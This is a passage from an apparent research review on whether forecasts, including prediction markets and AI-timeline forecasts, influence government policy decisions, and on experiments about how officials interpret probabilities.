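These figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened. Forecasting an 18% chance for every event would have given an average error of about 0.30, as good as the market's. But nobody could have known that share beforehand, and a flat 18% forecast would not have distinguished the six events that the market rated above 80%.

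Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, doubts that the study comparing the market with intelligence reports measured the reports' accuracy. The five readers made their own forecasts before reading each report, and he argues that these affected what they thought it implied. The readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also inferred the most accurate forecasts from the reports. Before reading the reports, the readers forecast about as well as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188 (lower is better). After reading them, they scored 0.150, though chance could explain their lead over the market (*p* = 0.087). Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from prediction markets.

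The study gives stronger evidence that the reports were vague. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, readers' estimates of the probability the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Two officials could read the same report and disagree about whether it implied that war was likely. The reports' reasoning was still useful. In 37 cases a reader moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate.

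People also often overstate what the tournament showed. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a paper for the foreign policy think tank fp21, Spokojny (2022) says that a team of trained forecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts by 30%. The closest public comparison is from the tournament's third year, when the Good Judgment Project's pooled surveys of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters were 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. The project's own prediction market did only slightly better than the agencies' market, so much of the 34.7% may have come from a better way of combining forecasts, which the agencies could have used with their own analysts.

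### Why analysts hardly used the forecasts

For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market and the tournament. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. One estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its lifetime, or one or two a year. None knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the tournament's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

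This evidence suggests that officials occasionally cited the market but never cited the tournament's forecasts. Both findings are uncertain because the reports are classified and the figure of 10 to 20 is one person's estimate. The findings also cover only written reports, so traders may have mentioned market prices in meetings.

The researchers sorted the interviewees' explanations under five headings:

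| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Using the forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see a probability as something they could act on |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to experiment |
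| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The market's history illustrates the bureaucratic problem. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, agreed to run it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to fund research, not to run a working system. Individual analysts also had reasons to stay away. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes, and another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. At a conference session reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that high-status experts have little reason to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they may well lose.

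Lack of interest may be partly a reasonable response to the questions forecasters were answering. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true unless the probability at which officials would act falls between the two. Nobody had linked the market's questions to a decision with a known threshold, so officials could not tell which differences mattered. Another interviewee complained that forecasters asked about whatever they could measure, which made intelligence more accurate but not more useful. At the Harvard session, Karger similarly said that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

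The percentages are less precise than they look. Samotin and colleagues took them mainly from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, rather than one about why someone ignored a forecast. They counted an obstacle if any one researcher thought an answer related to it. They found their interviewees largely through contacts in forecasting, so the sample is missing people who had never heard of the market.

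The 8% for transparency is probably too low. When the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast in an intelligence report, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were. One said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. This fits Karger's view that policymakers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers.

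Many interviewees thought that a single powerful supporter could overcome most of these obstacles, because analysts would supply the crowd's forecast if an under-secretary asked to see it. One interviewee suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief so that other offices would want to do the same. Another thought that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy.

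Requiring analysts to address crowd forecasts was more controversial. Sixty percent of interviewees would make analysts mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, but others feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania that helped to shape the research, recommended adding the use of probabilities to the agencies' standards for analysis and setting up a platform in a central office, with both classified and unclassified versions.

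Spokojny wrote that the policy process had essentially ignored the forecasts from both programmes. He cites a study of them, most likely the one by Samotin and colleagues, so his paper does not add independent evidence of low uptake. He does explain that publishing more forecasts might not help, because officials can pick the outside forecasts that support what they already believe. Early-warning systems, such as those for mass killings, may at least draw attention to a neglected danger, but officials still take no part in making the forecasts.

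Spokojny thinks it more promising to have forecasters use conditional forecasts to estimate how likely each policy option is to succeed. Officials would have to state a goal they could fail to reach, and anyone could later compare the option they chose with those the forecasts had favoured. For example, a government considering sending weapons to Ukraine would ask how many it could deliver, how many units it could train, and then how likely Russia was to retreat or escalate. He expects officials to resist forecasters who intrude on their territory, and he notes that nobody has rigorously studied whether conditional forecasts work in this role. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, found strong evidence that some forecasting tools work but judged much of the literature immature.

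### Programmes that ask about AI

Some later programmes put AI questions to forecasters with government readers in mind. Georgetown's CSET ran a public forecasting site called Foretell and, in a pilot project called Future Indices, used the site's forecasts to study broader trends, many of them in AI. Foretell later became part of INFER, which is now part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND can put forecasts in front of legislators through its researchers, who testify to Congress, and its staff there, who try to make its research useful to legislators. But there is little public evidence of what officials have done with INFER's forecasts, or even of how many were about AI.

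Governments have cited Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, at least three times. The British government did so in its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Dutch government in its policy on generative AI, and European officials in an explanation of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Epoch's research may also have changed the law itself by influencing the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but nobody has published drafts that would show whether it did. Much of Epoch's research measures past trends, so a government that cites it has not necessarily relied on a forecast.

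The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has said that it informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, advised senior American national security officials and informed research at important British and American agencies. Outsiders can't fully check these claims because, he says, the Institute can't make many of the details public. It has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British technology ministry, so officials there have at least heard its findings.

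Confidential advice is normal in government, so the public evidence probably understates how much officials use forecasts. But the Institute depends on grants, which gives it a reason to think well of its own influence. It has shown its case studies mainly to its funders and left them to judge the impact. Its chief executive accepts that someone has to show whether forecasts had a good effect on a policy, not just say that they informed it. One of the Institute's public measures is the number of prominent citations, which by itself can't show that anyone changed a decision.

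The Institute's best public example of a forecast influencing a decision involves a foundation. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and the results showed that progress on those tests had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better tests. It cited the tournament publicly and told the Institute that the results had played a part. This is good evidence that a forecast contributed to a decision, but a foundation can fund work without passing a law or winning a vote.

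Officials also rarely have time to turn a forecast into advice, a problem the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to solve with a competition. Its organiser says a policy official has 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In February 2026 the Centre published forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on work. Entrants used a four-page template, similar to those officials use, to set out a named leader's options and recommend one. They submitted 29 briefs, including one on how India could prepare for a crash in the AI chip market and another on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons.

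People with experience in energy, national security, the armed forces and AI policy judged the entries. When the Centre announced the results, it said it would help the best authors get their advice to the relevant decision-makers. The competition showed that people outside government can write a short brief based on a forecast, but not that any leader would follow one. The Centre could find out more by recording which options an official was considering before and after reading a brief.

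### AI decisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario forecasting AI progress. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The interview shows that Vance read the scenario and thought about its subject, but not that he accepted its dates or acted on them. The scenario's forecasters have revised their dates several times since, so an official who read only the original would now have an out-of-date forecast.

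Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed Congress in September 2026. A briefing like this is evidence that legislators heard an expert's views, but only their later actions could show whether it affected their decisions.

Congress has required defence officials to study AI forecasts. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to chair it, and it had to meet at least every three months. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and of technologies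 that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. It must also propose a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, and set measurable goals to guide the department's budget.

The section doesn't mention any particular forecast, probability or date. It doesn't define AGI either, although Lawfare, a legal analysis site, notes that an earlier version defined it as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. The committee will have to choose a definition before it can use an AGI forecast.

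The committee's timetable doesn't show which forecast legislators believed, if any. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, just before the month the AI Futures Project gives as its median for a superhuman AI researcher. The whole section expires at the end of 2027, more than twenty years before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. Legislators may have wanted quick answers because they expected AGI soon, or they may have set an ordinary deadline for a report.

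Other influences on the law are easier to see. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the law's drafters also had America's adversaries in mind. The committee must assess whether those adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against their use of it. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, counts the committee among the act's successes and describes its job as studying AGI "trajectories and timelines". Such a group may well have passed forecasts on to legislators, but calling the provision a success is not evidence that the group caused it.

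The committee's report will be a better test than the law itself of whether forecasts affect decisions, because its unclassified part must be public. If the committee recommends spending more on a defence because AGI has a stated chance of arriving before the defence would be ready, the report will show how the forecast affected the recommendation. A list of forecasts in an appendix would show only that officials had cited them.

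The most prominent AI decision of September 2026 is harder to link to any forecast. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

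In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord with the six companies that signed it. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards.

Internal controls and auditors are useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Officials could support them as the quickest measure available if they believed the earliest forecasts, or as ordinary good management if they distrusted every forecast. The choice of measures therefore doesn't show which forecast the White House believed. Vance had read *AI 2027* sixteen months before he praised the accord, but that doesn't show that the scenario led him to support the accord, or that he would have supported stricter rules without the worry about China.

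For each of these cases, the public evidence supports a different grade, and different evidence would raise it:

| Case | Highest level shown | Evidence that would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | Cited | Minutes in which officials added or dropped an option because of a market price |
| Good Judgment Project's forecasts | None known to the interviewees | A finished intelligence report that used them |
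| INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative | None established | An official's account of using a particular forecast |
| Epoch AI's research | Cited | Drafts of the AI Act that show where its threshold came from |
| Forecasting Research Institute's work for governments | Heard by officials, with more claimed privately | A published case that names the decision |
| Swift Centre briefs | None at the time of the results | A leader's options before and after reading one |
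| *AI 2027* | Read by the vice president | Records of a decision in which he or his staff relied on it |
| Hinton's briefing | Heard by legislators | A bill or amendment that its sponsor attributes to the briefing |
| Section 1535 | None for any particular forecast | A committee report that bases a recommendation on one |
| White House accord | None established | Drafts or testimony that link one of its terms to a forecast |

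### Incidents, business and China

Forecasts are not the only reason governments act; they also respond to incidents. One of the intelligence professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that agencies usually need a disaster on the scale of the 11 September attacks before they look for new sources of advice. Incidents have an advantage over forecasts because officials don't have to persuade colleagues that something could happen once it has happened. After Anthropic reported the Chinese spying campaign in November 2025, officials could still argue about how serious it was, but not about when AI would be able to do such work.

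Congress passed the defence act the following month. The order of events doesn't show that either the spying campaign or *AI 2027*, published that April, led to the steering committee. DefenseScoop reported on 8 December that negotiators from both chambers had already agreed on the committee, and a provision in an act of this size can take months to develop. Finding out what prompted the committee would require asking its drafters when and why they first proposed it.

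Incidents can also be a poor guide. A government that acts only after an attack will prepare for that kind of attack and may then face a different one, as Britain prepared for influenza and then faced COVID-19. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Harvard session that disasters will happen and officials should judge their success by how much harm they avoid. She wants predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision, with a person responsible for what happens next. Forecasts can help officials decide how to prepare even when people disagree about when the next disaster will happen.

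The influence of business and of rivalry with China is easier to document, because officials discuss both openly. On 23 September 2026, six days before the accord, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development, calling a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He also said that the department wanted to use American companies' commercial lead, and that up to 2 million people a week were using its own AI platform. President Trump had also argued that American restrictions would benefit China. In Congress, drafts of the next defence act reflect the same concern and include provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to the legal research group LawAI.

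Officials may have reasons they don't state publicly. A minister who privately worries about a 2027 forecast may find it easier to defend a policy by citing competition with China, since critics can attack the forecaster's record but few will object to staying ahead of a rival. Statements like Stanley's are therefore good evidence that rivalry matters to officials, but weaker evidence that forecasts don't matter to them.

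Stanley said that AI was accelerating quite rapidly and gave this as a reason to keep pushing for American dominance. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that companies must improve their models more slowly. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. All three men think that AI is advancing fast enough to matter now, but they disagree about whether losing ground to China is a greater danger than building the systems too soon. An earlier or more precise forecast date for AGI could make each of them more certain that he was right.

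## How officials respond to probabilities in experiments

Government records can't show what officials would have decided without a forecast, but researchers can test how forecasts affect decisions by randomly giving officials different versions of the same information. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in information is the likely cause. But the officials usually judge invented cases with nothing at stake. So far, the experiments on officials have covered war, climate change and development aid, and the closest experiment on AI tested members of the public.

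### Words or numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

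A percentage would have prevented that misunderstanding, but intelligence agencies have often preferred words. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood as a percentage. A common worry is that a figure such as 65% looks scientific even when it is only someone's judgement, so leaders may take risks on weak evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry on 407 officials studying at two American military colleges. Sixty-two percent were American officers at or just below the rank of colonel or its naval equivalent. A quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and the rest were foreign officers.

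The officials read about proposed military operations, including a raid on a compound in Syria to rescue three aid workers from ISIS. The researchers randomly gave some officials the chances in words and others the chances as percentages. They then asked how strongly each official supported the operation, and how strongly they supported waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. One version of the raid used these estimates:

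| Estimate | In words | As a number | What people usually take the words to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, special forces can retrieve them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The last column comes from a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues used for a different check.

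At Air University, 199 officials read only this version of the raid. Average support for the raid was 5.33 among those who read the probabilities in words and 4.52 among those who read them as numbers. That gap is nearly half a standard deviation, and one that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The numbers therefore made these officials more cautious, the opposite of what the critics feared.

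The result was much weaker at the National War College, where 208 officials judged the raid, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, with chances that ranged from discouraging to favourable. Overall, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be random variation (*p* = 0.49). For the version of the raid in the table, numbers lowered support by 0.92 points (*p* = 0.03), close to the result at Air University. But this was one of nine comparisons, and none of the other eight showed a reliable difference. Numbers did not reliably make officials bolder in any scenario, and only one scenario provides good evidence that they made officials more cautious.

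The figures in the table may explain that caution. The researchers converted "unlikely" to 35% because they used an official scale that divides the range from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts. People usually take the word to mean something nearer 16%, so officials who read numbers may have thought the raid about twice as dangerous for civilians as those who read words did. They could also multiply 0.65 by 0.80 and see that the raid had only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". Friedman and colleagues don't know whether numbers made officials weigh the risks more carefully or simply deterred them.

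The same confusion could affect advice about AI. An adviser who tells a minister that AGI is "unlikely" by 2030 may mean 35%, while the minister hears 16%. If a measure is worth taking only when the probability is at least 20%, the adviser's figure would justify it but the minister's would not. An agency that insists on words rather than numbers can still choose words that people understand more accurately. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists of probability terms from evidence of how people understand them. People understood these lists better than those then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

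### Officials who are too sure

Officials also estimate probabilities themselves. The researchers asked the National War College group for the chances that various statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages were less accurate than those who chose one of seven phrases, with Brier scores 14% worse. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the officials who used phrases.

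This doesn't mean an agency should stop asking its analysts for numbers. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers made other reasonable assumptions about what the phrases meant. The least accurate officials also accounted for most of the gap, and the more accurate half showed no reliable difference. The phrases may have helped weak forecasters just by giving them no way to say 99%.

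Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, followed this up with a much larger group. He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four colleges in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In most cohorts over 90% of students took part, so the results don't depend on who volunteered.

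Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

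An official could have scored 0.250 on the Brier scale by answering 50% to every question. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50%.

Overconfidence can lead an official to make the wrong decision about a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of an AI milestone is above 20%. An official who puts the chance at 10% would reject it. But if that official is no better calibrated than those in Friedman's survey, the milestone may be about three times as likely as they think, which would make the safeguard worth its cost.

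Officials who gave probabilities in words were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. They did worse on questions about the future than about the present, though Friedman warns that the forecasting questions may just have been harder.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the totals averaged 110%, and 244 were above 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A government consulting its advisers about AGI could therefore ask half of them for the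 chance that it arrives by 2030 and the other half for the chance that it doesn't.

About two minutes of training reduced some of the officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group read a short account, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it, and 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows whether the effect would last even a week.

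Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and one that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%, including when the estimate comes from someone else. This is reasonable for a hunch about an ordinary question but bad for forecasts of rare events. The biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, and raising that estimate to anything like 40% would be a mistake.

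Correcting for overconfidence can also make a careful forecast worse. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident overall. The analysts made their forecasts on the job, whereas the officials at the colleges answered dozens of survey questions quickly. An AI institute should therefore check its staff's forecasting record before telling them to be more or less certain.

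### How climate officials used a forecast

An overconfident official might still change their mind after seeing a good forecast. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. They interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 United Nations conference that produced the Paris climate agreement. More than half were negotiating for their countries, and eight led their delegations.

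Each policymaker first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%, although the conference later adopted a target well below 2°C. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. Officials who are asked to assign probabilities to a range of dates for an AI milestone are likely to give totals that don't add up to 100% either.

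The interviewers then described one path for future emissions, showed what 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four chances again, assuming emissions followed that path. The answers no longer depended on guesses about politics or economic growth, so Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of the models should have repeated the models' figures.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't change their answers. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of four probabilities as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The policymakers' average distance from the models fell by about a fifth, from 0.41 before they saw the projections to 0.32 afterwards. Their final answers were still closer to their own first guesses, at an average distance of 0.21.

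Negotiators moved less toward the models' estimates than other policymakers did. After adjusting for initial distance from those estimates and for confidence, negotiators ended 0.04 further away than the others. The difference was 0.06 when the probabilities were not rescaled. Only the 0.06 difference is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the evidence that negotiators moved less is weaker than the evidence that policymakers in general hardly moved.

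Negotiators may have been reluctant to give an interviewer figures that differed from their country's position. If so, their answers partly reflected that position instead of their own beliefs. Some may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given, because they knew enough about climate politics to doubt that countries would follow it. An official who hears a forecast of AI progress "without a deliberate slowdown" could make the same mistake by adjusting it for whether they expect governments to slow progress.

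Among policymakers who weren't negotiating, confidence partly explained how far their final answers were from the models. Those who were surer of their first answers ended further away. Negotiators ended about as far from the models whether they were confident or not.

In May 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with business students playing delegates in a simulated climate negotiation. The students had spent months preparing, and their first guesses were similar to the policymakers'. But they were less confident in those guesses, and a quarter of them adopted the models' figures almost exactly. These results come from the preprint, which gives the number of students as both 140 and 113. The journal issued a correction to the published article in April 2017.

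The researchers also tested three ways of showing the projections. Some policymakers saw only the average and a box that contained 90% of the models' estimates. Others also saw dots for the few models outside the box, or a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecast in all four temperature ranges except warming above 4°C. The format made no significant difference to the students, so a chart tested only on students may work differently on policymakers.

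An AI forecaster could copy this format by showing each panellist's date as well as the median. That might make the forecast more persuasive, but it would also help officials find an expert who already agrees with them.

### How far an official should move

Moving only part of the way towards a forecast is sometimes reasonable. The climate question was unusual because the projections almost completely answered it. AI forecasters disagree much more and have a much shorter record, so an official who reads one forecast should usually still give some weight to their earlier belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much.

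Suppose an official expects a milestone at the start of 2035, with a standard deviation of four years. This means that they see about a two-in-three chance of its arriving within four years of that date, before or after. They then read a forecast that gives the start of 2029. If both beliefs have the bell shape of a normal distribution, and the forecast rests on evidence that the official hadn't already counted,

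new date = old date + *k* × (forecast date − old date), with *k* = *s*²/(*s*² + *f*²).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the official's own belief and *f* is the standard deviation of the forecast. The official should give the forecast a weight of *k*, which is large when the forecast is precise and small when it is vague. The new belief has a smaller standard deviation than the old one because the official has more evidence.

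| Forecast | Standard deviation the official assumes | Weight on the forecast | New expected date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, standard deviation 2 years | 2 years (correct) | 80% | Early 2030 | 46% |
| Vague, standard deviation 8 years | 8 years (correct) | 20% | Late 2033 | 14% |
| Either of them | 4 years | 50% | Start of 2032 | 24% |

Before reading a forecast, the official put the chance of reaching the milestone before 2030 at 11%. An official who ignores the forecast's uncertainty, as in the last row, ends up with an estimate of 24% whichever forecast they read. They would wrongly act on the vague forecast if their threshold for action were 20%, and wrongly fail to act on the precise one if it were 40%.

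Vivalt and Coville (2023) call this mistake variance neglect. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, they looked for it in 400 people who work on development programmes, recruited mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level staff in government ministries and agencies. The others were researchers or aid agency staff ("policy practitioners" in the paper).

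The participants guessed how much two kinds of programme would raise school enrolment from a starting level of 90%. One kind paid families that met certain conditions, and the other provided school meals. For each, participants spread their probability over a range of possible effects. Vivalt and Coville then showed them hypothetical results from two studies, asked them to imagine that these were repeats of research on the same programme, and asked them to spread their probability again.

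The researchers randomly made the new results better or worse than each person had expected. They showed some people narrow confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is, and showed others wide ones or none. Because they knew each person's starting beliefs, they could calculate the updated belief Bayes' rule required and compare it with the person's answer.

People paid too little attention to how wide the intervals were, and they changed their estimates more after good results than after bad ones. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give. They would also be too sure of that estimate, with a 95% confidence range 31% narrower than it should be.

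Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain, even though they said they knew less about the programmes. Their expectations weren't necessarily worse, since as a group their guesses about payments to families were spread much like the results of 36 real studies that Vivalt had collected earlier. But each policymaker may have been too sure of their own guess.

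The three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence. But the experiment included only about 84 policymakers and could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't show that policymakers reason just as researchers do.

Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. In a practice question about temperature, people also changed their estimates more when they saw the middle half of the results as well as the confidence interval. Like the climate experiment, these findings suggest that a range alone is not the best way to show uncertainty.

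AI forecasters can't copy the sample-size method directly. Doubling the number of pupils in a school trial makes the result more precise, but doubling the number of experts on a panel adds much less if they have all read the same reports on AI progress. An official might mistake a large panel for strong evidence. Officials would learn more from how many of a forecaster's earlier predictions have come due, although for AGI that number is still zero.

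The effect of good news is also harder to predict for AI. A finance minister who hopes for growth may welcome a forecast that AGI will arrive early, while a security official may dread it. If each adjusts their views more towards forecasts they like than towards ones they dislike, the two could disagree more after reading the same reports.

All these experiments measured what officials said they believed or supported. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, came closer to measuring uptake in experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In one, they asked municipal officials how much they would pay to learn research findings. In another, they told mayors about evidence that reminder letters help to collect taxes, gave them template letters and checked whether the towns used them. Vivalt and Coville cite the work as evidence that policymakers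 value research on what works.

Even that experiment differs from giving officials an AI forecast, because the mayors received evidence about a cheap policy together with the letter they needed to carry it out. A forecast that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 does not include a policy, so an official who believes it completely may still do nothing.

### What happened when people saw an AI date

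The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment that varied the date of an AI milestone, but their participants were ordinary American adults. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that they surveyed 2,440 people in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while a control group saw no date.

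The participants then said when they expected machines to take over their own jobs and other people's, how sure they were, and how much they worried about it. They also rated policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more willing to support these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). According to the university's longer article, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit the abstract. Together, the three groups that saw a date were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about losing jobs when each group was analyzed separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that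 people may have found 2060 more believable.

The date probably had little influence on what people wanted from government, at least straight after they read it. The experiment found no effect. If its four groups were about equal, each had around 610 people, enough for a comparison between two of them to usually detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

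Judging by this result, a minister who hopes that an alarming date will win public support for retraining or a basic income will probably be disappointed. The result is much weaker evidence of how the minister would respond, because members of the public don't have a budget to spend or a law to draft before the date arrives.

The participants also saw a single year with no probability. Someone who read "2026" could dismiss the claim as unbelievable, which is harder to do with "a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040". The experiment therefore can't show whether people respond to the probability of a milestone, or whether they can tell a confident forecast from an uncertain one.

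Surveys of officials' opinions about AI don't answer those questions either. Researchers who asked local policymakers in the United States what effects they expect AI to have and how they would like to govern it concluded that local governments need more help to build expertise. Surveys like this can show what officials believe before they see a forecast, which is the starting point for Bayes' rule. But they can't show how a forecast would change those beliefs unless the researchers give different officials different forecasts.

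No published survey experiment appears to have tested how serving officials' decisions differ when they see different probabilistic forecasts of an AI milestone, or none. Researchers could do this fairly simply by describing a measure that is worth taking only if the milestone has at least a 10% chance of occurring, then randomly telling officials that the chance is 5%, 20% or 50%. Officials who used the probability well would mostly reject the measure at 5% and accept it at 20% and 50%. If support were as high at 5% as at 50%, officials would be deciding on some other basis.

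## What AI crisis games show about officials' choices

In a survey experiment, each official answers alone, but in a crisis, ministers question experts, argue with colleagues and try to agree on what to recommend. Tabletop exercises imitate those discussions. Players take on roles, hear about an invented crisis and talk through their response, usually in a few hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations about advanced AI, including a series called Infinite Potential.

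### One game from briefing to debrief

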